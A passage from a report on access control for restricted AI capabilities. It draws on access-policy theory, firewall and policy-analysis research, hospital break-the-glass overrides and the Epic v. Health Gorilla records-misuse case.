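3. The developer sends the key, and the viewer displays the report but blocks copying and printing.
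4. After seven days the viewer deletes the key, and the report becomes unreadable.

All of this relies on software that runs on a computer the hospital controls. Shevlane described the same difficulty for models on users' own machines, and music companies faced it too. An engineer can also photograph the screen or remember what it showed. A flaw that takes two sentences to describe is particularly hard to contain. An exploit has to leave the viewer before anyone can run it, unless the developer also supplies a closed test system.

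Sticky policies are still useful for honest customers. They can stop an engineer from emailing a report to the wrong person and remove old reports the team has forgotten. They offer little protection against an engineer who wants to take the information.

The developer has to rely on contracts, audits and penalties for the remaining duties. Park and Sandhu acknowledged in 2004 that usage control would also need business commitment and legal and social support. A contract can forbid the hospital from selling an exploit and give the developer the right to inspect the hospital's records of who received each report.

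The penalty has to be large if audits seldom find a breach. Suppose a testing firm could sell an exploit for $50,000, and the developer would discover one such sale in 20. If the firm cares only about money, the penalty deters it only when

    (1/20) × penalty > $50,000
    penalty > $1,000,000

Catching one sale in five would reduce the necessary penalty to $250,000. For a hospital, losing access and its reputation might be enough without a fine. A small firm that couldn't pay $1 million might take the risk. Neither fine would deter a foreign intelligence service that had obtained access through a front company.

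## How access policies fail as they become more complex

The hospital team's policy has two updates, ten tests for starting a session and seven for ending one. Each is reasonable on its own, but a developer would also have rules for banks, universities and testing firms, which would make it hard to tell what the whole set allows.

### A question that no algorithm can always answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems in which users can change the access matrix. They do so with commands, each of which checks that certain rights are present and then carries out some simple operations. The operations enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example:

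    command share(owner, friend, ability)
        if "own" is in (owner, ability)
        then enter "use" into (friend, ability)

A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can enter it into a cell of the access matrix that didn't contain it, and the system is *safe* for that right if no sequence can. An owner can always give a right away, so the test is useful only after removing trusted subjects. It then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right on their own.

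Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof makes an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and an "own" right links it to the next.
- The rights that a subject holds over itself record the symbol on its square. One extra right marks where the machine is and what state it is in.
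- Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another subject.
- The right that stands for the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can always detect leaks, because such an algorithm could also tell whether any given machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

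The hospital's policy may still be checkable despite this result. Suppose only the developer can enter "use" in the flaw-finding column. Once the developer is removed, as the test requires, no remaining command can enter that right, so it can't leak. The question would be much harder if AI agents could create more agents and pass rights to them under complicated conditions, because unlimited creation gives the matrix its endless tape.

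Some restrictions make safety decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Each command carries out only one operation | Yes, but it may take very long (the general problem is NP-complete) |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take even longer (PSPACE-complete) |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| The *take-grant* model, with fixed rules for taking and granting rights | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

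The one-operation restriction is unrealistic because even creating a file and assigning it an owner takes two operations. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the take-grant model to the same year as the general result. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* cover the case without deletion.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected the original paper's proof for one-operation systems, which had wrongly ignored deletions. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which includes giving a right back to someone who has just lost it. Asking whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start seems more natural, but they showed that no algorithm can always answer that question either.

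### Two sensible rules that conflict

A policy can be hard to understand even if nobody changes it. Suppose a developer distinguishes 6 types of user, 5 purposes, 8 categories of capability and 4 settings:

    6 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 960 cases
    7 × 6 × 9 × 5 = 1,890 cases, if each attribute may also be missing

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 1,890 cases would need 63 hours. Adding a fifth attribute that could take one of three values or be missing would raise the number of cases to 7,560.

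Nobody writes a separate rule for each case. One rule usually covers many, which keeps the policy short but also lets rules overlap. Consider two rules for hospitals:

- The emergency rule permits hospitals to use any capability for defence while they are under attack.
- The exploit rule denies hospitals the ability to write exploits, because running one could crash equipment that a patient depends on.

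The emergency rule covers 8 of the 960 cases (1 × 1 × 8 × 1), and the exploit rule covers 20 (1 × 5 × 1 × 4). They overlap in exactly one case, where a hospital under attack asks for an exploit to defend itself. The *combining algorithm*, which tells the decision point how to settle such conflicts, determines the answer:

| Combining algorithm | How it works | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permit overrides | One permit is enough, even if other rules deny | Permit |
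| Deny overrides | One denial is enough, even if other rules permit | Deny |
| First applicable | The first rule that applies decides | Depends on the order |

Deny overrides is usually the more cautious choice, but here it could leave the hospital unable to confirm a flaw that attackers are already using. Permit overrides would let the hospital confirm the flaw, but it would create a worse problem. The algorithm applies to the whole policy, so the emergency rule would also override a rule that denies access to stolen accounts, at the time when a thief is most likely to be using one.

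A better fix would be to add the exception "unless the hospital is under attack and the purpose is defence" to the exploit rule. The two rules then no longer conflict, and the denial for stolen accounts still works under deny overrides.

Exceptions are also easy to get wrong. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours. Each payment also needs an approved invoice, unless the manager is on the company's network. If someone wrote that exception as a separate rule that permits payments, it would also bypass the limit on hours, and managers on the company's network could make payments at midnight.

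### Rules that were wrong from the start

Companies seldom let outsiders see their access rules, but *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of rules from firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Organisations used these rules between 2003 and 2005. Wool checked them for 36 kinds of error that violate widely accepted security guidelines.

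In 42% of the firewalls, outside traffic could reach Microsoft networking services that computer worms often attacked. More than 60% had a rule that let some computers send any kind of traffic to any destination. Firewalls running newer versions of the software had no fewer errors.

Wool also gave each set of rules a complexity score. For one of the two brands, this was the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections, plus the number of computers and groups that the rules could refer to. More complex firewalls had more kinds of error, roughly according to this formula:

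    kinds of error ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

    complexity 100:     8 × 2 − 10 = 6
    complexity 1,000:   8 × 3 − 10 = 14
    complexity 10,000:  8 × 4 − 10 = 22

The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it came from organisations that had bought software to audit their firewalls, some apparently because they could no longer manage their rules. But the count leaves out rules that broke only an organisation's own policy, because Wool didn't know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do. A longer set of rules is more likely to contain each kind of error at least once, so the formula doesn't show that people write individual rules less carefully as the set grows.

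Wool recommends several small firewalls instead of one large one. By the formula, ten firewalls of complexity 1,000 would have about 14 kinds of error each, compared with 22 for a single firewall of complexity 10,000. Each part of the network would be better protected, but administrators might have more errors to fix in total.

Cloud services have similar problems. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) lists cases in which misconfigured services exposed data from millions of customer accounts, including at Dow Jones and Verizon. The systems followed their rules, but the administrators had misunderstood what those rules allowed. Zhou and colleagues note that working systems often grant more access than anyone intended.

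Excess access can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing crashes. A program that misuses memory often fails visibly, but a hospital program that lets one patient read another's record may run perfectly, and only somebody who knows the intended rule can tell that anything is wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to explain why automated bug-finding often misses access errors. Even a very good flaw-finding model would need information about what the hospital meant to allow.

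### Outdated rules and workarounds

A correct rule can become wrong when circumstances change. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed door locks or file permissions at five universities and non-profit organisations. Six of them said that nobody had told them about staff changes that should have altered someone's access.

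The underlying problem was that the work was split between people who knew what the rules should be but often couldn't see or change them, and people who could change them but didn't know what had happened in each department. One administrator sent managers a monthly list of who had access, but two of those managers checked the lists only once or twice a year.

Bauer and colleagues also cite the bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee who moved from monitoring trades to making them had kept access rights that were appropriate only for the old job. A restricted-access programme divides the work in the same way, since the hospital knows when an engineer changes jobs but the developer holds the access rules.

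People also work around rules that are written correctly. One administrator in the interviews put a keypad on every laboratory door after people kept getting locked out at night. When somebody phoned, the administrator read out a master code and changed it the next day. Another refused to enter any exceptions in the electronic system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into particular rooms. The electronic rules therefore did not show everyone who could get in.

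These failures need different remedies. A wrong rule has to be rewritten. An expiry date or a link to staff records can deal with an outdated one. A workaround often means the rule blocks something people need to do, so a stricter rule may only make the workaround more common. For example, a hospital engineer who can't get access during an attack will be strongly tempted to borrow a colleague's approved account.

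### How a computer can check the rules

Policy analysis tools turn the rules into a logical formula. Under deny overrides, the formula is:

    allowed = (permit₁ OR permit₂ OR ...) AND NOT (deny₁ OR deny₂ OR ...)

To look for a conflict between the original emergency and exploit rules, the tool asks a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to satisfy both at once:

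    user = hospital AND purpose = defence AND setting = attack
    AND user = hospital AND capability = exploit-writing

The solver returns the one conflicting case. If no such case existed, it would have proved that the rules never conflict. A computer could try all 960 cases here, but a solver can also handle attributes with an unlimited number of values, such as file names.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that can also compare two versions of a policy by looking for requests that one permits and the other doesn't. If the developer's policy contained only the two hospital rules and refused everything else, switching from deny overrides to permit overrides would change one case, and Margrave would find it. Racket's manual, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, shows a similar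 comparison for an academic conference, where the two versions differ on a reviewer who has been assigned a paper but also has a conflict of interest over it.

Amazon's Zelkova uses a solver to analyse policies for its cloud services. Tools like this can test a particular property, such as whether outsiders can read a folder, but somebody has to think of the property first. The 2025 study by Vatsa and colleagues therefore introduced a tool that describes everything a policy allows as a short pattern. In their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%. The low accuracy without the tool suggests that careful reading is a poor way to check even a small change.

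Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is easier to analyze because it omits some features. It always uses deny overrides, so an author who wants an exception to a denial has to write it into the denying rule. Its designers also limited what rules can compute so that a solver can decide whether a policy passes a given check. The solver examines one fixed policy, while Harrison and colleagues asked what could happen after any number of changes, so Cedar is consistent with their 1976 result. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) identified some questions about changing environments that an algorithm can still answer.

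None of these tools can check whether the attributes are true. With the exception added to the exploit rule, a solver could prove that a hospital gets an exploit only for defence and only while it is under attack. That proof would still be correct if any engineer could set the "under attack" attribute, but any engineer could then get an exploit at any time by claiming an attack and a defensive purpose. The proof would also be correct if a classifier labelled an exploit request as ordinary code review, but then the exploit rule wouldn't apply to the request at all.

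### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write policies from plain instructions, but the policies often don't do what the instructions say, even when the syntax is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 375 descriptions of access rules. More than 97% of the policies each model wrote were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude's passed every check on what they allowed.

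This test is strict because a policy fails if even one condition is wrong. Both models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks. The strict measure seems right for access control, because an attacker may need only one mistake.

Solvers can help models correct their mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 43% of the policies right. When they showed it which checks it had failed, with examples of requests that its policy handled wrongly, it fixed enough policies to reach 64%. Telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points. In a separate test with one invented organisation and a fixed set of actions, about a thousand training examples raised the small model's score from 8% to 95%. A developer whose policies use a stable, limited vocabulary might therefore get much better results than the general test suggests.

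Another approach is to split each instruction into parts, such as the subject, action and condition, before writing code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that this, combined with automatic checks and tests, raised the share of usable, correct policies from 15.3% to 50.3% on a set of 372.

AutoCedar establishes the intended meaning of a policy before writing it. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves a series of small statements, each tied to a sentence in the instructions. The system combines these statements into a minimum that the policy must allow and a maximum that it may allow, and a solver checks the policy against both. On 200 cases with known answers, AutoCedar produced 178 correct policies, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly.

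AutoCedar also produced 19 wrong policies that passed the solver's checks because the approved limits were mistaken. In 16 cases, those limits required access that the correct policy would have denied. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested whether human reviewers would catch such mistakes.

Success rates also depend heavily on the measure. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that 30% to 64% of its models' outputs exactly matched the expected answers for 714 sentences, yet 95.7% were faithful to the sentence. An exact match can be too strict a test because two policies can have the same meaning with different wording. But a rule that looks nearly right can still give access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only an identification number.

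Models have trouble reading policies too. The 2025 study by Vatsa and colleagues gave reasoning models 587 Amazon policies and asked them to predict the decision on 20 requests for each. The models were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), a model describing just three rules in plain language wrongly merged two that overlapped. A reviewer who relied on such a summary could miss a conflict like the one between the emergency and exploit rules.

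The 2025 study also argues more generally against using models to write policies. If an administrator can state exactly what a policy should allow, ordinary software can translate the statement into rules. If the statement is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the model's policy against. This argument seems too pessimistic, because a model can help find the ambiguities, though somebody at the developer would still have to resolve them. For example, a model could identify that a policy doesn't specify whether a hospital under attack may write exploits, which the developer might not have considered.

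### A few tiers or many detailed rules

The simplest response to these problems is to have fewer rules. A policy with three tiers of access and four settings has 12 cases, which a reviewer can check in less than half an hour. Administrators seem to prefer this simplicity. Four of those Bauer and colleagues interviewed tried to ban exceptions altogether because exceptions were hard to manage and easy to forget.

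However, coarse tiers give people access they don't need. Suppose 1,000 organisations each need three of the eight categories of capability, and their tier gives them five. That makes 2,000 unnecessary permissions, any of which a thief could use. Detailed rules would do as badly only if they wrongly permitted 40% of the 5,000 combinations of organisation and category that aren't needed. Some evidence also suggests that people use finer control well. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (2008), by the same group of researchers, compared the access that office workers wanted to give with the access they actually gave. A flexible electronic system matched their wishes better than physical keys did, and the policies they created with it were less permissive.

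But the developer knows in advance which extra capabilities a tier includes, so it can keep the most dangerous ones out. A mistake in a detailed rule could give someone access to any capability, and the developer may not discover the mistake until after an incident.

A reasonable compromise is to use a few tiers to grant access and detailed rules only to narrow it:

    allowed = the tier permits it
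              AND the target is on the register
              AND some of the allowance remains

Adding another test with AND can never allow a request that the policy already refused. At worst, a badly written test added this way wrongly refuses a request or fails to narrow access, and the tier still limits what the user can do. The order of the tests doesn't affect the decision, so the developer doesn't need a combining algorithm.

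This design would suit the hospital team on most days. But no extra test can give the team more access than its tier allows, so if the hospital needs an exploit during an attack, the developer has to provide a separate emergency procedure and decide who may use it.

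## Experience in healthcare

Hospitals have long had an emergency procedure of this kind for medical records. Suppose an unconscious man arrives at night after a bad reaction to a drug. The doctor on duty has never treated him, and couldn't open his records if only a patient's own doctors had access. He might die before an administrator could change the rule.

Many record systems therefore let staff override a refusal. This is called *break-the-glass*, after the pane that covers a fire alarm. The user gives a reason, the system logs it, and a supervisor can later decide whether the access was justified. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues write in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that both HIPAA and guidance from Britain's National Health Service specify the need for such overrides.

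Traditional access rules depend on their writers knowing in advance who will need access to what. *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues) starts from the principle that nothing should interfere with the delivery of care, so staff will sometimes have to bypass the rules. Hospitals are fairly well placed to deal with abuse afterwards, because the people who override a refusal are known employees who could lose their jobs and licences. But that threat deters abuse only if somebody reads the log and can tell proper access from improper.

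### When most access is an exception

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used overrides so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. Auditing the logs for misuse was not feasible because they were huge and the reasons recorded in them were either chosen from a fixed list or too vague to help.

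Ferreira and colleagues compared a hospital before and after it introduced break-the-glass. Portuguese law lets only professionals whose speciality is directly related to genetics see patients' genetic information. At the São João Hospital Centre in Porto, the ethics commission and the board of directors chose who belonged to this group, but until May 2009 the record system let other staff open genetic reports too. After that, anyone outside the group who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue.

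| | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Reports opened by the approved group | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts abandoned at the warning | None | 2,537 |
| Other staff's share of all reports opened | 84% | 84% |

Other staff abandoned 45% of their attempts, which Ferreira and colleagues count as unauthorised accesses prevented. This may overstate the warning's effect. The approved group never saw the warning, so other staff's share of accesses should have fallen if the warning had kept many of them out, but it stayed at 84%.

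One possible explanation is that people closed the window and tried again. Ferreira and colleagues raise this possibility because in 93% of the abandoned attempts the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button marked "I don't want to see this report". One of the three heaviest users of the override opened 131 reports and abandoned 128 attempts, as expected if that person closed the first warning nearly every time. Another is that the approved group had shrunk because some members had left the hospital. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

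Either way, people the policy was meant to keep out opened five of every six reports. A developer that saw this pattern in its own emergency procedure should consider whether the policy is wrong before it suspects the users.

### The reasons people give

The Porto system let users justify an override in three ways. Users chose "urgent" in 40% of overrides, claimed that they belonged, or deserved to belong, to the approved group in 27%, and typed a reason in 33%. In about half of the typed reasons, users wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test.

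The three heaviest users each had a favourite:

| User | Overrides | Usual reason | Times given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 137 | The report is urgent | 134 |
| B | 131 | I belong to the approved group | 131 |
| C | 126 | I requested the test | 124 |

People seem to write these entries more out of habit than to answer the question. The entries may all be true, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from the hundredth identical one, and someone reading a neighbour's report out of curiosity could enter the same words. If a form asked the hospital's security engineer why an exploit is urgent, the answers would probably become just as repetitive.

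The Porto log was small enough to review. Staff made about 70 overrides a month, so at ten minutes each a reviewer would need about 12 hours a month. But Ferreira and colleagues observe that organisations rarely monitor their logs regularly and tend to use them only when a serious breach needs investigation. User B's case would have been particularly easy to resolve. An administrator could have avoided all 131 overrides by adding B to the group if B belonged there, and otherwise somebody should have asked B to stop.

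### Fewer exceptions and better audits

Hospitals can use the override log to find out which access rules are missing. Rostad and Edsberg found that when staff gave informative reasons for an override, those reasons were a good starting point for working out how to meet the same needs without one. They wanted more structured and detailed logs for this purpose. In Porto, a rule that let doctors read the results of tests they had requested would have made at least 525 overrides unnecessary.

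But the hospital could not simply adopt that rule, because the law allowed access only to specialists in genetics. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how hospitals work. Rules learned from a log can also turn bad habits into policy. If nurses often look up their colleagues' records, a program that treats frequent access as normal will propose allowing it, so somebody has to decide which common practices are good.

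Software can also look for a clinical explanation of each access. The hospital's data may show that the patient had an appointment with the doctor, that the doctor ordered a test, or that the nurse and the patient were on the same ward. The reviewer then checks only the accesses with no such explanation. If the data explained 90% of 10,000 accesses, 1,000 would be left to review.

An appointment or order is much better evidence than a typed reason, because it usually exists before anyone opens the record. User C's claim to have requested 124 tests would be easy to check against the laboratory's orders. But a legitimate access can lack such evidence, as when a colleague asks for advice in a corridor. Checking for it also wouldn't catch a nurse who improperly looks up a former husband being treated on the nurse's own ward.

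For AI access, the equivalent would be a record that existed before the request, such as a repair ticket for the booking system or a signed contract for a penetration test. An attacker can forge a ticket, but forging one in advance that matches the hospital's other records takes more work than choosing "urgent" from a menu.

Ardagna and colleagues propose separating the exceptions that a hospital can foresee from those it can't. They divide requests into four groups:

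| Group | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal access | Permits it | A nurse reads the record of a patient in the nurse's care |
| Forbidden access | Refuses, with no override | A kind of access that reviewers have found to be abuse |
| Planned exception | Applies rules written for that situation | In an emergency, a nurse on duty reads another nurse's patient's record after completing a privacy form |
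| Unplanned exception | Permits it, logs it and leaves it for review | An employee who cleans surgical equipment looks up a patient's disease to choose the right cleaning method |

Supervisors review the unplanned exceptions and move them into the other groups. The cleaning employee has a good reason that will come up again, so the supervisor writes a rule for it. Over time, fewer requests should need an open-ended override, and the log should become short enough to read.

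A planned exception can have two kinds of rule. An *authorisation* permits access if its conditions hold, and a request needs to satisfy only one. A *restriction* sets conditions that must hold, and the system refuses any request that fails an applicable one. In the nurse's case, completing the form is part of an authorisation and being on duty is a restriction, so the system refuses a nurse who is off duty. If a nurse on duty skips the form, the request fails the authorisation and becomes an unplanned exception, which the system always permits, but a supervisor is shown the nurse's name.

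Restrictions bring back some of the danger that break-the-glass was meant to remove. Another of Ardagna and colleagues' example rules lets hospital staff read a record in an emergency only if the patient's own doctor is off duty. Because every applicable restriction must hold, the system would refuse a nurse if that doctor was on duty but busy in an operating theatre. Because the rule sounds reasonable, patients could be harmed before anybody notices this problem.

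### A treatment code that opens records elsewhere

Break-the-glass covers a hospital's own staff, but patients also move between hospitals, and their records have to follow them. In the United States, two national frameworks set the rules for exchanging records between organisations that may never have dealt with each other. One, Carequality, connects more than 600,000 care providers and 4,200 hospitals and supports the exchange of 1.2 billion documents a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*. The other, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), has government backing and went live in December 2023.

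Each request states a purpose. ONC's *TEFCA from A to Z* (2026), from the federal office that oversees TEFCA, lists separate procedures for treatment, healthcare operations, patients' access to their own records, and decisions about government benefits. A request for treatment works roughly like this:

1. A clinic joins through a company that connects it to the framework. That company is supposed to check that the clinic is genuine and will use the framework properly.
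2. The clinic asks for a patient's records and marks the request "treatment".
3. HIPAA permits sharing for treatment, so the clinic does not need the patient's separate consent for each request, as Paubox's *HHS adds oversight contractor after litigation over patient record misuse* explains.
4. The hospital that holds the records sends them.

The hospital relies on the code and on somebody else's vetting. This is purpose-based access control on a national scale, and once again the person who wants the data states the purpose. One benefit is that a doctor in Ohio can see what a hospital in Texas prescribed without waiting for an administrator there to investigate the request.

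### Epic v. Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sued Health Gorilla and several of its clients. Health Gorilla connects clients to both frameworks and has a duty to vet those clients. Three health systems and OCHIN, a health technology provider, joined Epic as plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs allege that the defendants took nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to treat the patients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, they say that companies then marketed records to lawyers looking for people to join class actions. They also allege that the companies used fictitious websites, shell companies and fake provider numbers to look like medical practices.

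Health Gorilla denies the allegations. It says that it suspended the connections in question when it learned of Epic's concerns, and that Epic is using the lawsuit to limit competition. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that this was a governance dispute that the parties should have settled through existing contractual procedures (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*).

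The case has gone differently for different defendants:

| Company | What the plaintiffs allege | Response or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Health Gorilla | Enabled clients to take records under false treatment claims | Denies it; the case continues |
| RavillaMed | Took more than 27,000 records in two months of 2025 and sent far fewer back | The case continues |
| Mammoth | Took records through Health Gorilla after a related company's ban | The case continues |
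| GuardDog Telehealth | Claimed to treat patients but passed their records to law firms | Admitted this in a settlement; a court barred it from both frameworks |
| SelfRx | Took over 100,000 records for financial gain | Says it doesn't know who took them; Epic dropped its claims |

GuardDog's admission is the strongest evidence so far. In the settlement filed on 13 March, the company stated that it had meant to provide long-term care and remote monitoring, but that this "did not happen" and its business had instead been to request, review and summarise records and give them to law firms. It also admitted that it got the records "by asserting a treatment purpose", according to Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). OPEN MINDS's *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality* reports that the court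 entered the judgment on 20 March. GuardDog had to delete the records.

GuardDog and Health Gorilla disagree about what Health Gorilla knew, and GuardDog's own statements are hard to reconcile. In the settlement, GuardDog said it had believed Health Gorilla knew about its work for law firms. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it of any use other than treatment. Days later, in a joint press release, a GuardDog co-owner said the company had always described its services to Health Gorilla as treatment "and they were". The co-owner added that the patients had authorised the requests.

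Health Gorilla says it held 21 recorded meetings in which GuardDog made the same claim. If so, the meetings show that a vetting company learns little by repeating a question. Health Gorilla could have asked a few patients whether GuardDog was caring for them. Similarly, to check the hospital security team's claim, a developer could phone the manager of the appointment-booking system and ask whether a test is under way.

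SelfRx's case is less clear. In *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, Olsen (2026) reported in June that Epic was dropping its claims and that SelfRx did not know who had taken the records. The dismissal does not prove whether SelfRx was guilty, but it illustrates that investigators can know which organisation's access somebody used without knowing who used it. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the overall case as pending.

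Part of the disagreement is about what counts as treatment. A nurse who summarises an injured patient's records for a lawyer might also notice a dangerous combination of drugs. Under the planning account of purpose, the test would be whether requesting the records was part of the best plan for the patient's care. The exchange code does not record this. Brendan Keeler, who advises on health data exchange, thinks a broad ruling could put other telehealth companies at legal risk if they combine some care with collecting records.

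### Who checks the requesters

A dishonest applicant needs to get past only one of the companies that vet newcomers. If five companies each reject 90% of dishonest applicants and their mistakes are independent, a dishonest applicant who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁵). Vetting companies also have a reason to be lenient, because the organisations they approve become their clients.

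A banned company's managers can start another company and apply for access again. This allegedly happened with a company called Integritort, according to a lawsuit described in HIPAA Journal. The plaintiffs say that after Integritort was banned from Carequality in October 2024, its former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, which began taking records through Health Gorilla. Integritort had previously connected through Particle Health. If the allegation is true, checking who owned Mammoth might have been enough to raise suspicion.

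AI developers face the same problem if customers can reach a restricted model through several cloud platforms, or if many universities can vouch for users. Any shared exclusion list would have to include both banned companies and the people who ran them.

How an organisation uses its access may reveal misuse that vetting misses. Doctors who treat a patient usually create new records, which other doctors can then request. The plaintiffs take the small number of records RavillaMed sent back as a sign that it wasn't treating patients. The number of records an organisation requests is another clue. If a practice with five clinicians took 17,000 records in a month, each clinician would have about 160 to read every working day.

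For an AI developer, a comparable warning sign would be a security team that finds dozens of flaws and never reports or repairs any. But people who know about such a test can prepare for it. The plaintiffs allege that some defendants added useless documents to patients' records to make it look as if they were providing care. A dishonest security team could similarly file worthless flaw reports, so the developer would have to check some of them with the vendors.

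Evading the check by putting false documents in a medical record may also harm patients, because the documents can mislead the next doctor. Misuse can also drive honest organisations away. According to the lawsuit, some of Epic's and OCHIN's customers have considered limiting their use of the frameworks or leaving them, which would make their patients' records harder to get in an emergency.

In January more than 75 health systems wrote to federal officials asking for central oversight. They argued that letting organisations vouch for their own purposes, and dividing supervision among many bodies, did not protect patients well enough. In June HHS, the US health department, announced extra reviews of the networks and their participants, and said it would refer possible fraud to investigators. It also hired a contractor to check compliance.

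The contractor, Alliance Global Tech, could receive up to $5.62 million over five years, including about $1.28 million in the first year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged*. Participants had exchanged more than 1 billion records through TEFCA by the time of the announcement, so the first year's budget is about an eighth of a cent per record. That is too little to investigate every request, so the contractor will have to look for suspicious patterns or check a sample. ONC has also discussed a new version of its vetting procedure with TEFCA's governing bodies.

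Choosing a neutral supervisor is difficult in an industry where the companies that report misuse also compete. Particle Health has an antitrust case against Epic, and in September 2025 a judge let its main monopolisation claims go ahead. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* notes that Alliance Global Tech's limited experience in health technology has drawn comment, while supporters think an outsider is more likely to be neutral.

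Don Rucker, a former head of ONC, told Fierce Healthcare that the case shows the limits of access based on permitted purposes. He would require permission from the patient, insurer or care provider, along with a signed agreement. Permission, like proof of authority over a server, is easier to check than a purpose, but it doesn't show what the purpose is. GuardDog's co-owner said its patients had given permission.

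### Emergency access to an AI model

Break-the-glass is a good bargain for medical records because a refusal can kill someone within minutes, while most improper accesses do much less harm. To compare this with a restricted capability, let g be the share of override requests that are genuine, D the harm done by refusing a genuine one, and M the harm done by permitting a false one. Letting people in is better if

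    g × D > (1 − g) × M

The numbers below are invented, and 95% of the requests are genuine in every row:

| Request | D | M | Harm from refusing | Harm from permitting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor opens a record in an emergency | 100 | 20 | 95 | 1 | Permit |
| Security team wants an exploit for routine work | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 50 | Refuse |
| Security team wants an exploit during an attack | 100 | 1,000 | 95 | 50 | Permit |

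Few requests for a restricted capability are as urgent as the unconscious man's case. In routine work, the security team can wait for a reviewer, and a virologist planning an experiment usually can too. Even in an outbreak, vaccine research takes weeks or longer, which leaves time for a person to consider an urgent application.

An attack on a hospital is closer to a medical emergency, since patients may depend on the systems that fail. But the security team has other ways to respond, such as disconnecting the affected computers or restoring a backup, and doctors can often work from paper for a while. A developer with a reviewer on call day and night could answer an access request within an hour. That would be far too slow for a doctor in an emergency department but acceptable for many security teams.

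The choice in the last row also depends heavily on how many of the requests are genuine. With those values, permitting is better only if the share is above about 91%. It might not stay that high, because attackers would soon learn that claiming an emergency gets them access to the model. This risk is smaller in hospitals, because an outsider normally can't reach the override screen without a staff account.

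Review after the event is also weaker for AI models, because the developer's log does not record any later attack. When a nurse reads a neighbour's record, the log shows the whole act, and the hospital can discipline the nurse. In this respect, a restricted capability is more like the exchange networks, where the hospital could not see what recipients did with records that had left its control.

The developer can improve the odds by reducing M. If emergency access could do only a tenth as much harm, permitting it would be better whenever more than half the requests were genuine. For the hospital team, the developer could limit the override in several ways:

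- Only engineers whom the developer has already approved may use it, and only on systems in the hospital's register.
- The engineer gets the result of a closed test instead of the exploit itself.
- Access ends after 24 hours or 20 requests, unless a reviewer extends it.
- The system immediately notifies the hospital's head of security and a reviewer at the developer, who reads every request within a day.

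The developer should also count how often each hospital uses the override. A team that uses it every week probably belongs in a higher access tier, or should have to explain why it has so many emergencies. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, even a narrow override would be hard to justify.

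## Experience in defence and intelligence

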